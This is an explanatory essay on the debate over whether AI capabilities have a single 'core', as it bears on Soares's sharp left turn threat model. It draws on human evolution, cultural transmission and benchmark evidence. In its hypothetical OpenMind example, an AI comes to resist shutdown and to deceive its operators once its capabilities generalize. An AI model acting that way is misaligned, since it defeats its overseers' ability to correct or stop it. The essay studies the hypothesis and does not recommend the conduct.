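# The "no single capabilities core" objection to the sharp left turn

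## Soares's argument and what a "core" of capabilities means

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could go wrong, set out in 2022 by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects that at some point an AI's capabilities will extend far beyond what its training covered, but that its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend, will not. One reading of the argument also assumes that general intelligence has a compact core, and that a system that acquires this core will improve in many fields together. Critics doubt that such a core exists, or at least that a system could acquire it suddenly.

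### Training, generalization and alignment

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for any input. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. Developers then give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the one they wanted, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over an enormous number of examples is called gradient descent. Language models acquire their skills this way, without anyone writing those skills in by hand. They learn to predict the next word of a text, and similar further training makes them more likely to give the answers that people prefer.

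A network generalizes when it performs well in situations unlike those in its training. For example, a network trained only on three-digit sums has generalized if it also gets six-digit sums right, which it could not do by memorizing its examples. Good behaviour has to generalize as well. Developers can check that a system does what they want in the cases they have thought to test, but it may stop doing so in other cases even if its skills still work there. Soares claims that capabilities will generalize further than good behaviour.

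### The argument of 2022

In the post *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that some team will build an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it more or less single-handedly threatens the world. He thinks it will probably do so without explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

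Soares's evidence that alignment will lag behind capabilities is human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They cannot do either for the sake of their genes, because they cannot reason about genes. Humans can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about fitness. In the analogy, natural selection stands for training, fitness for the developers' goal, and humans for the AI after its abilities have spread. Evolution is an outer learning process, which shapes the learner, and the learning a brain does over a lifetime is the inner process.

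Soares expects this to happen again because he thinks good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", so systems that start in many different places tend to end up with them. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons rest on "a simple logical structure", much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many facts about sharing out apples. But the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system is optimizing for. Accurate thinking serves nearly any goal, so learning it does not pull a system towards one goal in particular, and Soares sees no comparably strong well that would pull it towards the goal its developers prefer.

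Soares also holds that the gain in ability damages the alignment that was there before. Suppose developers have trained a system to accept being switched off. Once the system plans well, being switched off is an obstacle to almost any goal, so the training conflicts with its plans, and Soares expects the system to follow its plans. He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue objectives that its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, because the training that corrected this habit taught it to think accurately. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and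 the AI begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive people when deception helps.

Soares admits that much of this is assertion, describing himself as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". His one argument for sharpness is that the arrival of humans put a kink in the record of what living things can do, on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He also lists the replies he usually hears, without answering them. These are that natural selection was not optimizing very intelligently, that humans were perhaps not so far above the evolutionary trend, and that culture, rather than anything in the brain, may have made the difference. His case therefore consists of one historical example and a theory of why it should repeat, with no evidence from trained networks.

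Two of his footnotes matter for the later debate. In one, he says he means intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees do not, rather than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. Recursive self-improvement would be one way for the turn to happen, but humans far outstrip other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. The other footnote answers the charge that his view is unfalsifiable. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine it, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him that he was wrong, but too late to be useful. He gives little weight either way to language models' good answers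 to moral questions. These tests are rather thin, and Soares concedes that most of the advance warning he expects is evidence people have already seen, so those who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

### Where the word "core" comes from

In the post, Soares writes of a well and never of a core of capabilities. In his follow-up post, he again describes the turn as the moment when a system "slides into" the well. A core suggests a component that a system either has or lacks, whereas a system can be at different depths in a well. Soares says that humans, despite their advantage over chimpanzees, have not gone especially deep.

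The word "core" comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a numbered list of reasons for pessimism by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) In point 22, Yudkowsky proposes that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists at all instead of only a collection of special-purpose tricks. He adds that alignment has no analogous simple core. In point 21, he explains this asymmetry more clearly than Soares does anywhere in his post. If a system has a false belief, it makes wrong predictions, and gradient descent corrects the error. But if its goal matches the developers' wishes in every training case and departs from them elsewhere, training produces no error for gradient descent to correct.

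In point 15, Yudkowsky expects capabilities to grow fast and to break many of the conditions that alignment depended on at about the same time. He again uses humans as his example, but adds a detail that Soares leaves out. Human behavior diverged from genetic fitness late, during a burst of technology that included contraception, rather than when people took up farming, some 40,000 years into what he counts as a 50,000-year rise. If that is right, a general mechanism can be present for a very long time before its worst effects on alignment appear, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's claim that the capability gain and the alignment failure happen "in the same stroke".

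In August 2022 four researchers at DeepMind tried to make all this more precise. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the hypothesis into these claims:

- Claim 1: capabilities will generalize far, so that an AI performs well in many domains for which nobody optimized it.
- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in the different domains will generalize at the same time.
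- Claim 1b (optional): they will do so in a phase transition, an abrupt change as opposed to a steady one.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: humans will be unable to step in, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make enough progress on alignment.

Their summary uses the core as the argument for claim 1. They describe it as a most effective way of updating beliefs and selecting actions, and they label any account of what it consists in as speculation. The two optional claims make the threat worse, but a sharp left turn on this account requires neither simultaneity nor abruptness. They cite Yudkowsky's point 15 for claim 1a, which is a generous reading, because that point describes safeguards failing simultaneously and at most implies that skill in chemistry and skill in persuasion will rise together.

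In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of that team rated each item on Yudkowsky's list, and points 15, 21 and 22 were among those they disagreed on most. One respondent mostly agreed with point 22 but thought that "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple core for alignment. Another suggested that alignment might itself be an attractor for some system. If either is right, the asymmetry between capabilities and alignment fails even if capabilities do have a core.

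### Four things a core could be

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though they evolved under no selection pressure to do it. This defines general intelligence by its effects, so it could be one mechanism, twenty, or not a mechanism at all. People who argue about a "core" have meant at least four different things by it, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

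A core could be a simple learning process. Gradient descent is a short algorithm, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was built for language but also handles images, sound and games with almost no modification. Quintin Pope makes this point in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) and concludes that powerful cognition "mostly comes from simple learning processes applied to complex data". This kind of core is in the developers' code from the start, so it cannot arrive halfway through training, and what a system can do with it depends on the data. Pope accepts this kind of core but sees no reason to expect training to produce a second, much faster learner inside the model.

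Yudkowsky's core is that inner product, a mechanism that forms within the trained network and that the network then applies to every problem. Krakovna and colleagues mention consequentialism, choosing actions for their expected results, as one possibility. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, proposes a cycle of generating ideas, keeping those that hold up, and building on them. A review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes how such a mechanism might form. Early in training, the network is a loose collection of rules of thumb. Training strengthens the rules that are better at achieving goals, because they improve the network's score, until the whole behaves like a single coherent agent. That agent's goals need not be the ones the collection had been serving. The reviewer allows that this change could happen gradually or in a single switch, so the existence of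 the mechanism does not settle whether it would appear abruptly.

A general factor, which is different from a core of capabilities, is a single hidden number per model that accounts for most of the differences in many models' scores across many tests. Researchers often find one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind 75% of the variance among 156 language models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. But a factor describes how models differ from one another, and it would appear even if larger models with more data were better at everything for many unrelated reasons. Size does seem to play a part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarizes an analysis in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70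 with the logarithm of a model's number of weights. The study of 156 models also attributes its result partly to a weakness in current tests, too many of which measure the same thing. One can therefore accept the factor without accepting that a single mechanism produces it.

Finally, people sometimes use "core" to mean a threshold after which progress speeds up. The obvious candidate is the point at which AI systems contribute more to AI research than humans do. Pope rejects a sudden inner mechanism, but he grants in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that progress could speed up sharply at that point. Soares takes nearly the opposite view, since he expects the slide into the well and doesn't think it requires self-improvement. The research threshold is a property of the research process as a whole, so AI could cross it without any single model containing anything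 new.

In these terms, critics who raise the "no single capabilities core" objection reject the inner mechanism and claims 1a and 1b. They see no good reason to expect training to produce one compact mechanism that abruptly raises ability in every domain at once. They need not dispute the simple learning process, the general factor or the research threshold, and a critic can hold only part of the objection. One of the DeepMind respondents, for example, mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's point 15 but added that "fast need not imply discontinuous", allowing for fast progress without an abrupt jump. People who doubt the core can still be pessimistic. In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of Yudkowsky's case, including that safety methods which work on weak systems will not work on powerful ones, but says he is "not yet convinced" of the simple core. Pope goes much further than either.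 He holds that a system's abilities broaden as its training data broaden, and he bases this on a reading of human history that credits culture with what Soares and Yudkowsky attribute to a general mechanism in the brain.

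## Whether the human leap came from a core or from culture

Soares and Yudkowsky infer a general mechanism in the human brain from the fact that humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not. This inference depends on there being no better explanation, and their critics offer one. They argue that human brains never differed much from those of other apes, but that humans became able to inherit what earlier generations had learned.

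### Ngo's version of 2021

The AI researcher Richard Ngo put this explanation to Yudkowsky in a written debate in September 2021. He doubted that the brain's basic algorithms had changed much since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, because the two species' brains are so similar and the separation is so recent. He pointed instead to the size of human brains, the rich culture in which children grow up, and minor adaptations that help people learn from one another, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry.

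Ngo was developing an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had pointed out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for anything like inventing technology. Their failure to invent much is therefore weak evidence about how general their intelligence is. Ngo argued that this selection was missing because a talent for technology helps an animal little without an accumulating culture, and culture accumulates only when copying is accurate.

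A toy calculation shows how much accurate copying matters. Suppose each generation retains a fraction f of the knowledge it inherits and adds one unit of its own. The total levels off at 1/(1 − f) units, which is 10 units if f is 0.9 and 100 if f is 0.99. So a modest improvement in copying can make a population ten times as knowledgeable, even if nobody's brain gets better at solving problems.

Ngo concluded that AI would not get a similar boost later, since systems that learn from human writing have culture from the start. Yudkowsky replied that he had a more detailed picture of what current designs lacked but would not publish it, because a correct list would help people build AGI. That may be a sensible policy, but it leaves his side of the argument without an account others can check.

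### Pope's argument and its arithmetic

Pope quantified the cultural explanation in April 2023. His first premise is that animals learn far faster than species evolve. A brain adjusts continually, while natural selection changes the mix of genes slightly once per generation. Death destroys what the brain has learned, so in most species only evolution builds on its earlier results. Human culture let part of each generation's learning survive, so learning began to accumulate too, and human ability rose sharply. Pope thinks that brains had been improving smoothly, but that this mattered little until people could pass on what they learned.

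Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. In that time, one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture, the equivalent of about 120,000 updates survives each generation. Pope rounds this down to estimate that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

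The estimate is crude because nobody knows how to compare the information in a brain update with that in a generation of selection, though Pope thinks the brain update probably contains more. His conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off, because on the same assumptions culture would match evolution's pace if it kept just one part in 1.2 billion. But the arithmetic cannot show that the passing on of knowledge is what changed.

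### From human history to AI training

Pope then argues that AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning. In an edit to *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he compares the genome to the training code, which sets up the learning process, and the connections between a person's neurons to a network's weights, which store what the learner has learned. Evolution acts on the genome and cannot write a parent's skills into a child's brain, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the weights, so each step starts from the results of the last.

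Pope argues that to reproduce the human leap by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Researchers have tried milder versions. One method, Model Agnostic Meta Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one, and a follow-up study got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

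Developers usually train each new model from scratch, so they discard the computation used to train earlier ones. But they would gain little by recovering it, because each leading model uses several times more computation than its predecessor. If every model used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and AI development lacks it, then evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. He compares evolution to a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because its managers fit landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers learn nothing from these explosions about whether their own cars will explode.

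The claim about reserves has held up less well than the rest. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected in 2023 that a chatbot forgets a new idea as soon as the user starts another conversation, whereas a person would remember it. So AI systems do lose some of what they learn. A commenter under Pope's post answered that training used far more computation than these conversations, so even perfect retention would not give AI systems a learning process stronger than gradient descent. That answer depends on how developers divide computation between training and running models, and the commenter qualified it with "at least currently".

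Another commenter later asked whether very long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, now meet Pope's conditions. The reply was that they resemble an animal's life only loosely, because training can adjust the weights in response to what is in the chain, while evolution has no access to what an animal learned, and because the model begins each chain with all its earlier training intact. These differences are real, but a model that works on a problem for days and then forgets how it solved it is still wasting learning in much the way Pope describes. Nobody in the exchange showed that the waste is anywhere near a factor of 100,000.

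### A simple learner and a great deal of data

Pope accepts one kind of core, a simple learning process. In *My objections*, published a month before the evolution post, he extends this to people, saying that human brains probably differ from other primates' brains mostly in scale. People who face an unfamiliar problem cannot redesign their brains, but they can read a book about it, ask someone, or run an experiment, all of which Pope regards as ways of changing their own training data.

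On this view, humans gained their range of skills over centuries by extending the available "training data" into new fields, a process Pope says we sometimes call science. A sudden gain in breadth would then require a sudden extension of the data. In a comment quoted under his post, Pope also rejects the idea of a core that "wakes up" inside a model. He treats AGI as shorthand for a flexible enough learner trained on data that cover a wide enough range of useful behaviour.

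This account has a gap, because early humans had no library to learn from. Humans had to produce the data themselves, and the question of what enabled them to do so is close to the original question.

### Whether anyone knows why culture took off

Kulveit disputes the historical account, pointing out that many animals pass on more than genes. They teach their young, let them imitate, hand down useful microbes, and leave behind altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Since evolution has repeatedly found ways around the genetic bottleneck, Kulveit finds it odd that no animal before humans gained the vast benefits of doing so. Pope's own arithmetic makes this harder to explain, since an animal with a similar brain and lifespan that preserved one part in 100 million of its learning would already be accumulating knowledge more than ten times faster than it evolved.

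Pope replies that cultural transmission in other animals has already reached its limit. Lion cubs learn to hunt by watching adults, but their own cubs will learn about as much as they did, so each generation gets the same advantage over what its genes alone would provide. In humans the amount passed on kept increasing, so knowledge could build up. This is a good answer to the claim that animals refute the theory, but it explains the human leap by the removal of a limit on cultural transmission rather than by its existence. Pope says that explaining why humans in particular escaped the limit was not his main purpose.

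Kulveit doubts that the channels were full. He cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, and which make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. He takes this as a sign that monkeys could copy far more than they do. The inference is shaky, since a neuron's response to watching an action does not show how much the monkey learns from it. But his broader point still holds. Ancestral humans may have had plenty of capacity to transmit knowledge but lacked something worth transmitting, or an efficient code for it, such as symbolic language. He imagines a world in which an ancestor could cast a spell by repeating 128 particular bits exactly. More capacity would be useless there without the right bits, and progress would jump once somebody found them.

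He also lists rival explanations under Pope's post. Competition to outwit other humans may have driven up brain size, or humans may have domesticated themselves by selecting against aggression, which allowed larger groups to cooperate. Or ideas may have begun to spread faster than they died out, as a virus does when each case infects slightly more than one other person instead of slightly fewer. A tiny change in the rate of transmission would then be enough to make a culture spread instead of fade.

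The thread's best evidence for culture comes from a commenter's summary of *The Secret of Our Success*. Young children do about as well as young chimpanzees on most cognitive tests, but much better when they can solve the task by imitation. Kulveit replies that some 10,000 generations of living with culture have shaped today's children, so their talent for imitation could be a result of the leap rather than its cause. He adds that chihuahuas differ from wolves in many ways, but this doesn't show that ancestral chihuahuas had a hidden reserve of loyalty.

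The timing is hard for any single explanation to account for. Our species is about 300,000 years old, while farming began about 12,000 years ago and arose independently in several places. One commenter suspects that the brain's organization kept improving for most of the time in between, which skulls would not show. Another, on a copy of Pope's post, asks why complex farming societies pulled so far ahead of other human groups if the decisive change came much earlier. Pope could answer that larger populations and writing increased what people passed on, but his arithmetic does not predict when this should happen.

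In a thought experiment from the discussion of Pope's post, a species passes knowledge perfectly from parent to child until it reaches the highest level of ability it can, its "knowledge ceiling". Meerkats with all their ancestors' knowledge would presumably still live like meerkats, only somewhat better. Knowing how the ceiling rose among human ancestors would settle the matter, but nobody in the debate has a way to measure it. If it rose smoothly, Pope is right that culture caused the human leap. If it rose abruptly at some point, something in the brain changed as well, and Soares's account could still be right.

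### Whether a known mechanism is still evidence

Mowshowitz objects that if understanding how something happened made it useless as a guide to other cases, we would have to discard nearly every argument from precedent. He also argues that if civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout and humans who consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would surely have become less worried about a sharp left turn. The history that did occur ought therefore to make them more worried.

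Pope replies that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Soares treats the human leap as almost certain if learning systems in general tend to make sharp leaps, and almost impossible if they don't. Pope considers the leap almost certain either way, because culture would have produced it, so observing it is not evidence that learning systems have this tendency. Pope also regards Mowshowitz's slow civilization as close to impossible.

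The logic is sound, but it requires near certainty about the history, and Kulveit denies that we have it. Suppose someone gives Pope's explanation a probability of q and grants Soares that the leap could not have happened unless either that explanation or the general tendency was true. The likelihood ratio is then 1/q. At 50% confidence in Pope, the human leap doubles the odds of a general tendency, which would raise a prior belief of 10% to about 18%. At 80% confidence, the same prior rises only to about 12%. "No evidence" is therefore too strong, but even on assumptions that favour Soares, one historical case cannot support anything like his level of confidence. Mowshowitz later granted that if the leap was sufficiently overdetermined, there is no reason to cite it, and people should discuss the underlying mechanisms instead.

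### Selection and accumulation

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. He compares a human lifetime to a training run, and evolution at most to the researchers' search for good settings. But he thinks Pope has explained only part of what humans did.

Byrnes's cycle consists of generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. He says Pope discusses the generation and transmission of ideas at length but leaves out selection and accumulation. That is a little unfair on accumulation, since Pope's theory centres on knowledge building up across generations. But errors can accumulate too, and Byrnes wants to know why the surviving ideas get better, which Pope's arithmetic on how much survives doesn't explain.

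His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics despite receiving no new data. Humans built all of modern mathematics without software to check their proofs, because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and they got better at judging with practice. On a larger scale, people 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and no outside party has since given humans better brains or training material, which they wrote themselves.

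Byrnes distinguishes this internal judgement, which he calls discernment, from testing ideas against new evidence. Natural selection relies entirely on tests, and pure mathematics can proceed almost entirely by discernment. Most science needs both, but Byrnes thinks scientists rely on discernment to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. He points out that some scientists achieve far more than others with the same amount of measurement, which would be hard to explain if data were the only bottleneck.

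Pope had addressed much of this before Byrnes wrote, in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023). He argued that an AI system can progress beyond human level only if it can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Developers can then train it on the good ones and repeat the process, so the system improves on its own. The rules of chess and Go determine who won, so the process can continue a very long way. Strategic planning and designing nanotechnology without experiments have no comparable test. AI systems have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures, which fits this pattern to the extent that software can check the proofs.

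On AXRP, Filan suggested to Pope that humans have learned ways of thinking and built institutions that help in many sciences at once. Pope denied that better reasoning by itself yields new capabilities. He said that each domain requires its own data, and that the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR did not go on to work out molecular nanotechnology from it. Filan replied that one can still become better or worse at learning from such data. Pope agreed, and added that AIs will eventually be better at it than humans.

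This concession brings the two positions closer than Pope and Byrnes suggest. A skill at learning from data that carries over to new domains is general, and it would raise ability in many of them. Pope's requirement for data limits how fast ability can rise, particularly where experiments are slow, but the skill is still general. Byrnes's argument requires new data to matter less than Pope thinks, on the grounds that published papers already contain a great deal of evidence that nobody has analysed well. They disagree about how much can be worked out through good judgement before another experiment is needed, and the answer probably differs between mathematics and biology.

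Selection and accumulation still do not amount to the compact inner mechanism that Yudkowsky describes. Natural selection has all three of Byrnes's ingredients without having a mind, and a scientific community can have them even if no member does. Discernment may also be many skills rather than one. A mathematician's sense of which conjectures are promising comes from years of mathematics, and it does not make her a good judge of military strategy. Byrnes can reply that the same brain could have acquired either kind of judgement, but that is an argument for a general learning process, which Pope accepts.

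Accumulation looks even less like a core. A person who discovers a mistake can correct a belief for good. Byrnes wrote that, as of January 2025, a public AI model could keep a correction only within a single conversation unless its developers trained it again. A method that let models update themselves permanently might remove that limit, and the effect could be large and rapid if their judgement were already good. But the method would add a form of memory, and the general ability would be spread across whatever the model had learned before. Byrnes himself expects the transition to be "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, and allows that it might take a couple of years.

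## Whether trained models show a core

Trained models offer more direct evidence than human history, because researchers can compare hundreds of them and examine a single network at many points in its training. Before most of this evidence existed, Ajeya Cotra and Thane Ruthenis made opposite predictions about it.

### Cotra's and Ruthenis's predictions

Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in 2022 that she did not expect a jump in AI's generality from "stumbling upon a deep core of intelligence". This surprised one reader, who thought the ability to automate AI development was a central example of such a core, since it would make many other abilities far easier to attain. Cotra disagreed. Coding models already did small parts of a researcher's work, and she expected later models to do progressively more. She thought this might happen quickly, but she did not expect a long period with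 little going on "until something snaps into place". She distinguished finding a new core from gradually improving the core or cores already known, so she wasn't denying that some abilities are general.

Her forecast did not require a general learner either. She had once thought an AI would need to master unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do before it could transform the world. By 2022 she thought coding models working on tasks similar to their training data could speed up AI research first, and that efficient learners would come later.

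Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A system just short of Turing-completeness is fundamentally more limited than one that has it, and Ruthenis thinks the same is true of the ability to model any situation, however unfamiliar, and plan within it. Language models, in his view, had only a vast tree of ready-made modules with blanks to fill in. A model can work out 3 plus a nonsense word that stands for −1, but only because training has already given it a module for variables. He credited these models with "a wealth of crystallized intelligence, but zero fluid intelligence", and did not expect larger ones to be different.

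A commenter replied that Turing-completeness is a very low threshold, which extremely simple systems meet and general-purpose computers crossed decades ago without becoming intelligent. If general intelligence works the same way, the neural networks of the 1990s may already have had it. Ruthenis answered that universal computation is only a prerequisite, and the decisive part is a planning algorithm that can use any new concept immediately. Someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe could read the rules, see that the centre square is valuable, and beat a random opponent without practice. But researchers have combined planning with universal computation in many ways, and the critics observe that most of the gains came from other improvements. This is a good reply to the analogy, although researchers may not have found the right planner yet.

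Ruthenis also says the mechanism could form some time before anyone notices a jump in ability. At first it might get little of the network's computation, or older habits might override it, much as modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilizations. This possible delay makes his theory hard to test, since smooth test scores are only weak evidence against it. The one proof he suggests, an AI that invents a new field of science, would in his view come too late to be useful. He also said that the models of 2023 had stale ideas and had made no scientific breakthroughs, which is easier to check.

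### Whether skills rise together

If one mechanism did all of a model's thinking, improving it should raise scores on every test. Scores do mostly rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to about 80 open models. This method finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum explained roughly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4% of the variance in newer models. That component has as much variance as 9.5 tests combined, while a component from random data would rarely have more than 1.8 tests' worth. No other component exceeds what chance would produce.

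In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the organisation's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component captured only about half the variance. That figure is not strictly comparable with percentages from factor models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, including errors specific to one test, while a factor model estimates those errors separately.

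Release dates are a more serious problem. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories), so coding scores predict mathematics scores nearly as well as they predict other coding scores. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Differences in release date can make test scores correlate strongly. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that depends on the model's release date and an independent part for each skill. If the date part has four times the variance of the skill part, any two tests will correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the first component of ten such tests will capture 82% of the variance. Among models released within a few months of each other, the date part might have only a quarter of the variance of the skill part, and the correlation would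 fall to 0.2. Developers could produce this pattern simply by spending more on every skill each year.

Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world, where developers must work on each ability separately and customers want all of them. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. Epoch AI slightly favors the contingent explanation, partly because of the second component in its data, which is high for models that are good at computer tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. The highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, so this is a hint at most. Epoch AI finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on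 specialized training data, which would be less necessary if skills transferred freely.

Other results fit a mixture of skills better than a single skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number, which predicts its scores well, but some models do better than their number predicts in one field and worse in another. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a test of code generation and a test of difficult general knowledge correlate at only 0.04. Some weaknesses also remain as other abilities improve. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reports that newer models are much more accurate than older ones but barely more consistent when they repeat the same task, and that the more capable ones tend to be worse at admitting that they don't know an answer.

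The factor studies therefore give little reason to prefer Cotra's view to Ruthenis's, or the reverse. Cotra expects familiar abilities to improve together, and Ruthenis can attribute that whole pattern to a growing collection of modules.

### Whether skills appear abruptly

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gives the best example of an abrupt inner change. An induction head is a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will come next. The researchers tracked 34 language models through training. In models with at least two layers, these circuits formed in a narrow window early in training, and in the same window the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Single-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed no such change. The evidence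 that the circuits caused the improvement was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

An induction head is compact, appears suddenly and helps with text on any subject, so gradient descent can produce something like a small core. But it appears near the start of training, and the models that had it in 2022 were still far from general intelligence. Both facts fit the commenter's view that the threshold is low better than Ruthenis's view that it is high.

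Ruthenis's preferred comparison is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had grokked a form of addition. They found that the general solution formed gradually while test performance was still poor, and that the visible jump came when the network discarded what it had memorized. This supports Ruthenis's claim that inner change can precede visible change, but gives less support to his claim that the inner change is itself discontinuous.

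Sudden jumps on tests can also come from the scoring method, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly did so under just two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is exactly right. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

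The same thing happens with long tasks. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will finish 60%, and at 99% it will finish 90%. Someone who saw only the finished tasks might think the model had acquired a new faculty, when it had only become more reliable. A model that is 99% reliable has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and halving its error rate raises that to about 138. Steady reductions in error can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of the tasks it can do. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

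Some jumps are real. Zhao, Qin and colleagues, in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained small transformers repeatedly on tasks such as counting and addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the general solution and one that failed. The chance of success rose gradually with network size. A developer who trains one very large model sees only one of these outcomes, and so could see a real jump. However, the experiment tested particular skills and is not evidence that unrelated skills would jump in the same run.

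### Whether training in one field lifts others

Transfer between fields is a more direct test of a shared mechanism, because researchers can train one skill and measure the rest. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that improved at mathematics did not improve correspondingly in other fields. The researchers then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, carried their gains into other fields, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Internal measurements suggest this is partly because reinforcement learning disturbed what the model already knew much less than imitation did, so some of the apparent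 transfer may be an absence of forgetting.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found limits to transfer between fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They assembled 92,000 problems in six fields and compared training within a field with training across fields. Models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other fields, but improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on problems of the same kind. Mathematics, coding and science are also common in pretraining text. Pope would predict this pattern, since he expects abilities to broaden with the data. A general planner of the sort Ruthenis describes should have helped with logic puzzles too.

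By late 2026, developers were using far more reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that software can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included some tasks without such checks in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

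These tasks require something like Byrnes's discernment. So far, success on checkable problems has not given models human-level discernment everywhere. Two tasks are a small sample, though, and newer models may still be better at them than earlier ones were.

### The record of 2026

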